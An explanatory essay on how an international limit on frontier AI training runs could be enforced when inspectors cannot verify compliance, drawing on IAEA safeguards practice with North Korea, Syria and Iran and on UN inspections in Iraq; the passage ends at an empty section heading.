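# Enforcing limits on frontier AI training when compliance cannot be verified

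## What does it mean to act on a failure to verify?

A training limit forbids developers to train an AI model above a stated size, or of a stated kind, without permission. During training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts its training data well. Running the finished model is called inference. Proposals usually state the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during the run. Anyone who drafts such a limit has to decide whether enforcement starts when somebody has established a breach or when inspectors cannot confirm that there was no breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, can already act when it cannot confirm compliance, and some proposals for AI agreements copy its rule.

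Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and one developer owns a cluster with the computing capacity of 5,000 Nvidia H100s. In May, inspectors ask what the cluster was used for in March. The developer hands over its job logs, but nine days are missing, from the 10th to the 18th. The developer says that a storage server failed and that the cluster was running inference for ordinary customers on those days.

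The nine-day gap in the logs is long enough for a forbidden training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, the whole cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in nine days. A run exactly at the limit would take a little under six days. The remaining logs do not show whether a forbidden run took place.

### The two triggers

Under a violation trigger, enforcement starts only once the inspectors have established a breach, and nine missing days are not enough to establish one. The inspectors can keep asking, and a whistleblower or a leaked file may give them the evidence, but until then the developer carries on as before.

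This arrangement is weak because the developer holds the evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the inspected side the Prover and the inspecting side the Verifier. It points out that one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another state's computers are doing. Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show which job it ran on a given day. The Prover therefore holds nearly all the useful evidence, and a violation trigger gives a Prover with something to hide a good reason to get rid of that evidence.

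Under a verification trigger, the missing days can be enough for the inspectors to report a failure to verify, which is a formal finding that the evidence is insufficient to conclude that the developer kept the limit. That finding starts whatever the treaty prescribes, perhaps a halt to new training on the cluster until the developer fills the gap. Inspectors can make this finding without judging the developer guilty, and in the invented case they may well believe the story about the server.

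Lawyers would call this a shift in the burden of proof, which determines who must supply the evidence and therefore who loses if there is none. The standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be, matters at least as much. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that a forbidden run took place. A violation trigger fires when p is high, say above 0.9. A verification trigger fires when p is not low enough, say anywhere above 0.05. Inspectors who weigh nine missing days against a plausible story and an otherwise clean record might settle on 0.2, which would fire only the verification trigger.

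The two rules disagree about every case between 0.05 and 0.9, and a drafter can widen or shrink that territory by moving either number. A verification trigger that required only a p below 0.5 would behave much like a violation trigger with the standard of an ordinary civil court, where "more likely than not" is sufficient. What remained of the difference would be the burden: who loses when nobody can produce anything. (No inspectorate needs to compute p. The number only makes visible a choice that the drafters make anyway, whether or not they notice it.)

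Both rules lead to mistakes. Suppose the inspectors' estimates are well calibrated and they assign p = 0.2 to a hundred developers, of whom about eighty kept the limit and about twenty broke it. The verification trigger fires on all hundred, producing about eighty false alarms (enforcement against a compliant party), while the violation trigger fires on none and misses about twenty violations. Which outcome is worse depends on how much a halt would harm a compliant developer and on what a forbidden model could do.

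### Refusing, failing to convince, getting caught

Inspectors may issue an adverse report in two very different situations. One is refusal, where the developer has the March logs and will not show them, or keeps the inspectors out of the building. The other is a failure to convince, as in the version of the case described above, where the developer has given the inspectors full access and answered every question, but its evidence still falls short.

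In another version, the inspectors catch the developer with a stored model that it never declared. The model has 40 billion parameters and comes with records of training on 6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up training text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP here. That is over the limit and small enough to fit into the nine days.

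The hidden model sets off both triggers. Refusal to allow inspection is harder to handle under a violation trigger, because it doesn't prove that a training run took place. Drafters can fix this by making refusal itself a breach. The developer would then have broken its duty to cooperate, but nobody would have shown that it broke the training limit, and the two offences may deserve different responses.

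Refusal is also weak evidence of a hidden run, because honest parties have reasons to refuse too. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance would make them less secure. Even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other strategically valuable information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. An intelligence service that shares a data centre with a commercial developer would want to keep inspectors out whether or not anyone there had broken the limit.

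A verification trigger changes the outcome most when a party fails to convince verifiers that it complied, but this is also when the trigger is most likely to hurt someone innocent. The failure can result from an accident, sloppy record-keeping, or the lack of any technique that could produce the evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for the people who built them.

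Refusal and failure to convince are hard to tell apart in practice, since a developer who had deleted the logs on purpose would tell the same story about the server. Inspectors can look at whether the developer reported the failure in March or only when they asked in May, and whether it offered substitutes, such as customer traffic or interviews with the engineers who were on duty. Prompt reporting and offers of substitutes cannot restore the nine days, but they may lower p.

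A failure to verify also requires that somebody tried to verify. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had opened no official investigation. On that account, the OPCW had neither found a violation by Russia nor failed to verify its compliance. A rival government's accusation differs from an inspectorate's finding, so a treaty with a verification trigger has to specify whose finding counts.

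Even a finding of guilt does not automatically lead to enforcement. The IAEA inspects, weighs evidence and reports, but as Wasil stresses, it has no power to punish. What follows a report depends on the UN Security Council and on individual states. The word "trigger" can mislead, because it describes the condition under which a response may or must begin, and a government with a veto can still stop that response.

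### Why it is harder to show that nothing happened

Suppose the developer wants to prove that it trained a small chatbot in February, a run of 10²³ FLOP, which the treaty allows. One genuine set of records for that run is enough, whatever else the cluster did that month. The inspectors might read the logs, examine copies of the model saved during training, and repeat a short stretch of the training.

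By contrast, no single record, however genuine, can support the claim that no forbidden run took place in March, because a forbidden run could have used any chip time the record does not cover. Harack and colleagues list this "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

The invented cluster's 5,000 chips supply 3.72 million chip-hours over the 744 hours of March. At the speed assumed above, a run at the limit uses about 694,000 of them, less than a fifth of the total. The developer can document 22 days perfectly and still have 1.08 million chip-hours of unaccounted compute, meaning available chip time whose use it cannot document to the inspectors' satisfaction. The good records for the other 22 days are some evidence that the developer is orderly, but they do not reduce the amount of unaccounted compute.

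Still, proving a negative is easier for chips than for most things. A chip has only so many hours in a month, and an hour that it demonstrably spent at full load on inference was not available for training. If a developer accounts for enough hours this way, it shows that too few were left for a forbidden run. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, people can copy data and algorithms freely, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and measure. Research has no such fixed total to account for, so a verification trigger fits a limit in FLOP far better than it fits a ban on a line of research.

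The sum works only if it starts from the right total, and that total comes from a declaration, the inspected party's own statement of what it has and what it did. Inspectors test whether the declaration is correct (what the developer declared is true) and complete (the developer declared everything it had to). If the logs list inference for 20 March but the chips were training, the declaration is incorrect. It is incomplete if the developer has an undeclared second cluster in a warehouse abroad, and inspectors could not discover that cluster from the first cluster's logs, even if those logs were flawless.

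Completeness is probably the harder of these to establish. A developer can rent chips in another jurisdiction, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions, and may also be able to split one large run across many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that such splitting will reduce efficiency only slightly, and they conclude that governance has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. On that assumption, a full account of one cluster supports a claim only about that cluster, and showing that the developer kept to the limit requires an account of every chip it could have used. Arms control uses challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice, for suspected sites that nobody has declared. According to Wasil, the OPCW's inspections can begin within 12 hours of notification.

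Under one scheme in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the computing power would check the notification before granting access. That would give governments a good picture of reported training runs, but they could easily miss unreported ones. A developer that owns its chips, or describes a training job as something else, could go undetected unless someone also accounts for the remaining chip time.

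Sources disagree about how well anyone could produce such an account today. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified if states adopted them now, but could be after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more hopeful about a narrower question. It lists the division of computing power between training and inference among the things that can be verified "today or in the near future". The two assessments differ partly because Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

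If their rating is right, a strict verification trigger adopted now would be set off by nearly every party with a large data centre, so a finding against any one of them would reveal almost nothing about who trained what. Drafters would have to accept a weaker standard at first or delay the trigger until the means of verifying compliance exist.

### Where limits on training stand

International limits on training remained proposals in early December 2026. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, for example, would place inspectors inside laboratories and data centres to catch unapproved runs. The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but none of the reports of those talks cited here mentions a limit on training. The two countries held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold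 first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, and then announced a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange for November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it. The next formal round was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news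 site 聯合新聞網. During the Shenzhen visit, Trump also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The White House accord is a voluntary domestic arrangement, whose signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

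## How does the IAEA act when it cannot verify that nothing was diverted?

The IAEA has two rules for reporting a state to the UN Security Council. The first, in its founding Statute, applies when a state has violated its safeguards obligations. The second, in the safeguards agreements that states sign under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), applies when the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material was diverted. Under both rules, the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, makes the decision rather than the inspectors. The Board has used the second rule against North Korea and something close to it against Iran, but it seems never to have used it without also finding a breach.

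### The Statute and the model agreement

The IAEA Statute opened for signature in October 1956, more than a decade before the NPT, and its drafters wrote Article XII.C for states that received nuclear material or equipment through the Agency. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it "shall" call on the state to remedy it at once and "shall" report it to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for material and equipment back, and the Agency may suspend the state's membership privileges. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that anything harsher, such as sanctions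 or military action, is up to the Security Council.

States have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. Alvira notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the term appears neither in the NPT nor in the safeguards agreements. Neither the Board nor the General Conference, the assembly of all the Agency's member states, has since tried to define it, presumably to keep room for unusual cases. In practice the Agency understands the term broadly. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, lists the Agency's own examples in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (UNIDIR, 2020). They include hiding nuclear material, obstructing inspectors, and preventing the Agency from verifying. A state that blocks verification has therefore already broken its agreement, and the Board can act under the Statute without a special rule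 for failed verification.

That special rule is in the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on this model and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Inspectors then check that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons or to "purposes unknown".

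Under paragraph 18, the Board may decide that an action by the state, such as opening a building, is "essential and urgent" for verification. It can then call on the state to act without delay, even if the state disputes the Agency's reading of the agreement and has started arbitration.

Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it may make the reports and take the measures that Article XII.C provides for. Nobody has to show that material went missing or that the state did anything wrong. The IAEA has explained that a suspected breach and an inability to verify would lead to the same reports, even if the obstacle was technical. On that reading, paragraph 19 covers a state that gave inspectors full access but lost its records in a fire, like the developer whose storage server failed.

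UNIDIR contrasts the word "may" with the "shall" of the Statute and concludes that reporting is in practice at the Board's discretion. The Board must also take account of the assurance that earlier safeguards have provided. If inspectors lose access to one storeroom in a country where seals and cameras cover everything else, the Board has a good reason to wait. It must also give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance. This puts the burden of proof on the state, but the drafters set no deadline and did not specify how much reassurance would be enough, so a majority of the governments on the Board decides whether the state has met that burden.

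A state that disagrees with the Board's finding cannot take it to arbitration. Paragraph 22 sends most unresolved disputes about the agreement to three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides, but it excludes findings under paragraph 19 and any action the Board takes because of them.

The Agency can also request a special inspection when ordinary inspections leave questions open. Routine inspectors may visit only "strategic points" that the state and the Agency have agreed on in advance. If the Agency considers the state's information and explanations inadequate, it may seek extra visits or access to other places under paragraphs 73 and 77. It must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the wider access. If the state refuses, the disagreement goes to the Board or to arbitration, unless the matter is urgent enough for paragraph 18. In North Korea's case, about seven weeks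 passed between the request for a special inspection and the finding under paragraph 19.

### Iraq and North Korea

For its first two decades, the NPT system mostly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret programme in Iraq to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had been inspecting regularly. Routine checks of Iraq's declared material had given no warning because Iraq had left most of the programme out of its declarations.

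The Board responded by insisting that states' declarations be complete as well as correct. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that inspectors could carry out special inspections at sites that a state had not declared. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force two months later and became the first serious test of this policy.

In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant in Yongbyon and dated them. One component of reactor plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several operations over about three years. North Korea had therefore probably separated more plutonium than it had declared,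 but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

The waste from those operations might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores, and North Korea appeared to have disguised one of them. It called them military sites and kept the inspectors out. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused again. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month to grant it. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

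The Board voted on 1 April, by 28 to 2 with 4 abstentions, to report North Korea to the Security Council. Its resolution found both that North Korea was in non-compliance with its agreement and that the Agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion.

This is the clearest use of paragraph 19 on record, but it is a poor example of enforcement based on non-verification alone. The inspectors had physical evidence that the declaration was wrong, and the state had defied an express demand from the Board. Even a government that thought only violations should trigger enforcement could have voted for the resolution. Paragraph 19 also let the Board address the plutonium itself, by recording that it could not rule out diversion without claiming to know how much plutonium there was or where it had gone.

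In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but still refused access to the two sites. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence about past plutonium production. The Board then suspended technical assistance, one of the few penalties it could impose itself, and North Korea left the Agency. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, under inspection, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal postponed the investigation of past plutonium production for years. It collapsed in 2002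 and 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

### May the Agency ask a state to show that nothing is hidden?

In North Korea, inspectors had to use an exceptional procedure to request access to two sites, which led to confrontation. Programme 93+2, a reform effort in the 1990s, tried to make wider access routine and led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement. A state that accepts the protocol reports on far more of its activities, including research that involves no nuclear material, and gives inspectors access to the whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste. By June 2025, additional protocols were in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA.

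The Agency's conclusions also depend on the protocol. For a state with both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, once it has evaluated the state as a whole and found no sign of undeclared material or work. For other states with comprehensive agreements, its conclusion covers only the material they declared.

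None of the eight states whose non-compliance cases reached the Board had an additional protocol in force at the time, UNIDIR reports. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the early cases, such as Iraq and North Korea, came before the protocol existed, and a state with something to hide has every reason not to sign. (The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counts only six cases of non-compliance. The difference is probably South Korea and Egypt, whose undeclared experiments the Board discussed without a formal finding.)

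Lawyers disagree about what the Agency may demand of a state that has not accepted the Additional Protocol. Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, has argued since 2012 that the Agency oversteps its mandate when it judges such a state by whether it has undeclared activities. On his reading, a comprehensive agreement requires inspectors only to verify that the material a state has declared under safeguards has not gone to weapons. He argues that assurance about anything undeclared belongs to the protocol, which is voluntary and does not bind a state that has not accepted it. Joyner applied this argument to Iran, whose file the Agency kept open partly because it could not give assurance that nothing undeclared existed there.

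The Agency bases its authority to look for undeclared material on the word "all" in the model agreement. In paragraphs 1 and 2, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the Agency has the "right and obligation" to ensure that they cover all of it. If the agreement covered only declared material, a state could escape safeguards on a tonne of uranium by not declaring it. The provision for special inspections supports the same reading, because the Agency may seek one whenever the state's own information is inadequate. After Iraq, the Board concluded that the agreements had always given the Agency authority to check that a state's declarations were complete. An IAEA booklet on strengthened safeguards accordingly describes credible assurance about the absence of undeclared material as a task for the Agency.

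The Agency has the stronger argument that it may check whether a state's declarations are complete, because both the agreement's text and the Board's actions in 1993 support it. Joyner's objection is stronger when the check is inconclusive, since that result alone does not put the state in breach. Paragraph 19 avoids this difficulty by allowing the Board to report a state without finding a breach. But it covers only material "required to be safeguarded under the Agreement", so whether it applies to suspected hidden material depends on the dispute over "all".

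### Syria and Iran

In 2011, by contrast, the Board found Syria in violation on incomplete evidence. Israeli aircraft had destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to cooperate further over the site, but the Agency never called for a special inspection. In May 2011 the Director General concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, which Syria should have declared. In June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance for not declaring it and to report the case to the Security Council, which took no action. A conclusion of "very likely" was enough for the Board to find a violation, so withholding evidence does not necessarily protect a state from such a finding.

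The Board moved much more slowly with Iran. In 2019 inspectors sampled a site at Turquzabad, near Tehran, where Iran had declared no nuclear work, and found particles of processed uranium. Samples from other undeclared places raised similar questions. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the Agency, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily. As an IAEA (2023) report recounts, the Agency then warned that it would not be able to confirm that Iran's declarations were correct and complete, and in June 2022 the Board called on Iran to take up the Director General's offer of talks. By November there had been no progress, and the Board invoked the "essential and urgent" wording of paragraph 18.

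IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the Board later asked for a full assessment, by the spring of 2025, of the undeclared sites and the Agency's ability to verify that nothing was diverted. The assessment concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. According to the IAEA, the Director General told the Board that the Agency could not provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the open questions.

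On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. It also found that the Agency's inability to give assurance about Iran's nuclear programme raised questions for the Security Council. As in 1993, the Board made findings about both the state's conduct and what inspectors could not establish.

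The Board did not report Iran that day, as doing so required another resolution (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In a joint statement, France, Germany, Britain and the United States called the resolution it had just passed an opportunity for Iran to finally answer the Agency's questions (FCDO, 2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

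Iran's envoy thinks the resolution led to the attack a day later, and told the Agency that the timing exposed the hidden agenda of the resolution's sponsors, as Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reported. An air campaign of that size takes more than a day to prepare, so the vote is very unlikely to have been its origin, though it may have influenced the timing or served as a justification. Alvira cites reports that it did both, and for that reason stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not prove the existence of a secret weapons programme. Other inspected states will still have noticed the sequence. If an attack can come one day after such a finding, a state has more reason to fear the finding, and perhaps less reason to reveal where its facilities are.

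The strikes also left a far larger gap in verification than the earlier dispute over old traces. Inspectors had been verifying Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium, but they stopped all verification when the attacks began, according to the IAEA (2025). The Agency estimates that Iran then held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kg of this is at one site, but how much survived is unclear. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that Iran notified the Agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the Board's vote. Inspectors were due there the following day, but the bombing stopped the visit, and the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

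Inspectors temporarily regained some access. In September 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on inspection procedures. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities, but that Iran had sent no account of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June Grossi told the Board that the Agency could not effectively fulfil its safeguards obligations anywhere in Iran except at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA 2026).

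The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes the Agency's preceding report, which stated that it "could not verify the status" of the inaccessible facilities and their nuclear material. So an inability to verify was now the most pressing concern, but the Board still rested the referral on non-compliance. (The Arms Control Association dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026. The Straits Times and Alvira both place it in June 2025, and on the newspaper's account the resolution of June 2026 told Iran to declare its remaining stocks and let inspectors verify them.)

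Iran and the four Western governments disagree about whether Iran is unable or unwilling to open the sites. Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible" because of the strikes. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four governments replied in November that, according to Grossi, no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. President Pezeshkian has offered to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which sounds more like bargaining than inability. But rubble and the risk of renewed bombing are real obstacles. Days before the September vote, President Trump was talking publicly about striking another Iranian site.

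The referral has changed little so far. Russia and China, which can veto any new Security Council measure, joined Iran in denying that the referral had a legal basis. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025, through a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal. In a report of 13 November, the Agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Six days later, the Board heard that Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter.

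### The states about which the Agency draws no conclusion

If the Board acted on failed verification alone, it would have to act on more than 100 states. The IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2024 covered 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 137 of those also had additional protocols. For 75 states, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61 with both agreements, it could conclude this only about declared material. A further 45 had no additional protocol, so they could not receive the broader conclusion. The Agency therefore gave no assurance for 107 of the 182 states that they had declared everything. The figures for 2025 are similar. An EU statement to the Board, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 whose evaluation is still under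 way.

The Agency takes "all" nuclear material to include hidden material, and by that standard it has not verified that any of the 107 states has declared everything. Read literally, paragraph 19 might apply to each of them. The Board has reported only a handful of such states, and none of them simply because the Agency had not drawn the broader conclusion.

The explanation is partly legal, because a missing conclusion in the Agency's annual statement is not a finding by the Board. The Board acts on a specific report from the Director General, and even then it only "may" respond. It probably matters more that many of the 107 states have little or no nuclear material. The chance that one of them is secretly making weapons is tiny with or without a protocol, so their evaluations can stay open for years at almost no risk.

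The process starts with a specific sign that something is wrong, followed by the state's failure to explain it. According to UNIDIR, inspectors classify a difference between a plant's records and what they observed as a discrepancy. If it involves enough nuclear material that a bomb might be possible, they treat it as a possible anomaly and report it to the Director General. Restricted access and signs of undeclared material are also anomalies. In every case the state first gets a chance to explain. The Board acted against North Korea, Syria and Iran after specific signs had emerged: plutonium samples in North Korea, a bombed building in Syria and uranium particles in Iran.

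Drafters of a training limit could copy the wording of paragraph 19 without realising how much the Agency relies on this filter. The parties that inspectors struggled to verify would mostly be owners of large clusters, who could feasibly carry out a forbidden run. Leaving their cases open for years would be much riskier than leaving open the case of a country with no nuclear industry. Those enforcing such a treaty might have to act on gaps in verification alone, which the IAEA's Board has so far avoided.

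One clear benefit of this avoidance is that the Board has not reported Ukraine to the Security Council, although the Agency drew no broader conclusion for the country for 2025. The reasons were outside Ukraine's control.

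## What happened when other inspected states had to show absence?

The UN Security Council has been less cautious than the IAEA's Board. After the 1991 Gulf War, it made lifting sanctions on Iraq conditional on Iraq showing that its forbidden weapons were gone. Iraq had destroyed its hidden weapons within months, but in secret and with few records, and it never managed to prove it. In 2015 the Council agreed that sanctions on Iran would return automatically unless the Council voted to stop them. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been more hesitant. They have apparently never used their toughest kind of inspection, and they did not penalise Syria until seven years after inspectors began to question its declaration.

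### Iraq's missing records

Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, obliged Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and its missiles with a range above 150 km, and to give them up under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The Security Council had banned Iraqi oil exports in 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and the ban would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met all the requirements. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Iraq had to satisfy the most sceptical of them. Nobody had specified what evidence would be enough, and UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, later wrote that the resolution's lack of specifics had led to controversy and uncertainty.

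Iraq at first declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and hid the rest, along with its biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The inspections were more intrusive than Saddam Hussein had expected, and in July 1991 he ordered the destruction of large numbers of hidden weapons. Iraq admitted part of this in March 1992. Only a handful of senior officials knew of the decision, and subordinates rarely received written instructions, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission on intelligence failures.

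The secret destruction was itself a breach, because inspectors were supposed to supervise it. It also left them unable to calculate how much anthrax remained. To show that none did, Iraq had to establish both how much it had made and how much it had destroyed. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it in 1991, but it had little evidence of the amount made and no convincing evidence of the amount destroyed. Its latest declaration also omitted some 650 kg of imported bacterial growth medium, enough to make about 5,000 more litres.

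UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, and Iraq did not let their successors in for almost four years. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) then declared that Iraq was already in "material breach" and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would constitute a further material breach, which the Council would meet to assess. Continued violations would bring "serious consequences", which the Council did not specify. Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* describes the text as a compromise, after France and Russia objected that the original American and British draft set too low a threshold for military action.

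So being unable to account for old weapons was not explicitly a breach. But it mattered a great deal in practice, because anyone who believed the weapons existed could treat their absence from the declaration as an omission.

### What Blix reported, and what was there

By January 2003, Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General during the North Korean dispute, led UNMOVIC. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Council on 27 January that Iraq had let his inspectors into every site they had asked to see, promptly in all cases but one. Iraq was much less helpful with evidence. Its declaration of about 12,000 pages was mostly reprints of earlier documents and seemed to settle none of the open questions.

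One of these questions concerned chemical bombs. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000 dropped. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. No inspector had seen them. The figure of 6,500 was the difference between two Iraqi records, and an error in either could have produced it.

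Iraqi officials asked for the benefit of the doubt. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) replied that his inspectors presumed neither that Iraq had forbidden weapons nor that it had none, and that evidence and full transparency might help where presumptions could not. The inspectors had by then carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. The samples they had screened were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Blix warned the Council not to assume that the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for existed, though he could not rule it out.

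Iraq was by then offering substitutes for the lost records. It proposed to measure the anthrax and nerve agent ingredients it said it had poured into the ground in 1991, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that this was still possible. It also named 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. In March, Iraq was digging up an old disposal site and had found eight complete bombs. By then the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms.

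Inspectors established several missile violations by Iraq. It had imported 380 missile engines in breach of resolution 687, and it had rebuilt forbidden casting chambers, used to make missile motors, after UNSCOM had ordered their destruction. Its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 km in a test, 33 km beyond the limit, and outside experts unanimously judged the missile forbidden. Iraq disputed this, then gave in. Blix (2003) told the Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that by 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under supervision, along with two of the casting chambers. He thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, even with an active Iraqi effort and continued outside pressure. A United Nations account of the meeting describes a split between members who wanted more time for inspections and others who insisted that Iraq had acted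 only under the threat of force.

The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March and the American-led invasion began the next day. That same day, Blix presented UNMOVIC's draft programme of work to the Security Council, according to his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003).

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country for the weapons and found that the alarm about them had been false. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) summarises its findings. Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Occasional finds of old chemical munitions did not amount to a stockpile, and the group found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. However, Iraq had failed to declare several missile research programmes,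 and Saddam hoped to resume some forbidden work once sanctions ended.

The group also found that Iraq told its military leaders in 2002 to cooperate completely with the inspectors. But Saddam had reasons to stay ambiguous about the weapons. He feared that Iran would exploit Iraq's weakness if it knew they were gone. Earlier disclosures had also gone badly for him. In 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, Iraq handed over many documents. The documents proved that Iraq had lied before, and inspectors demanded more.

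### Was the rule to blame?

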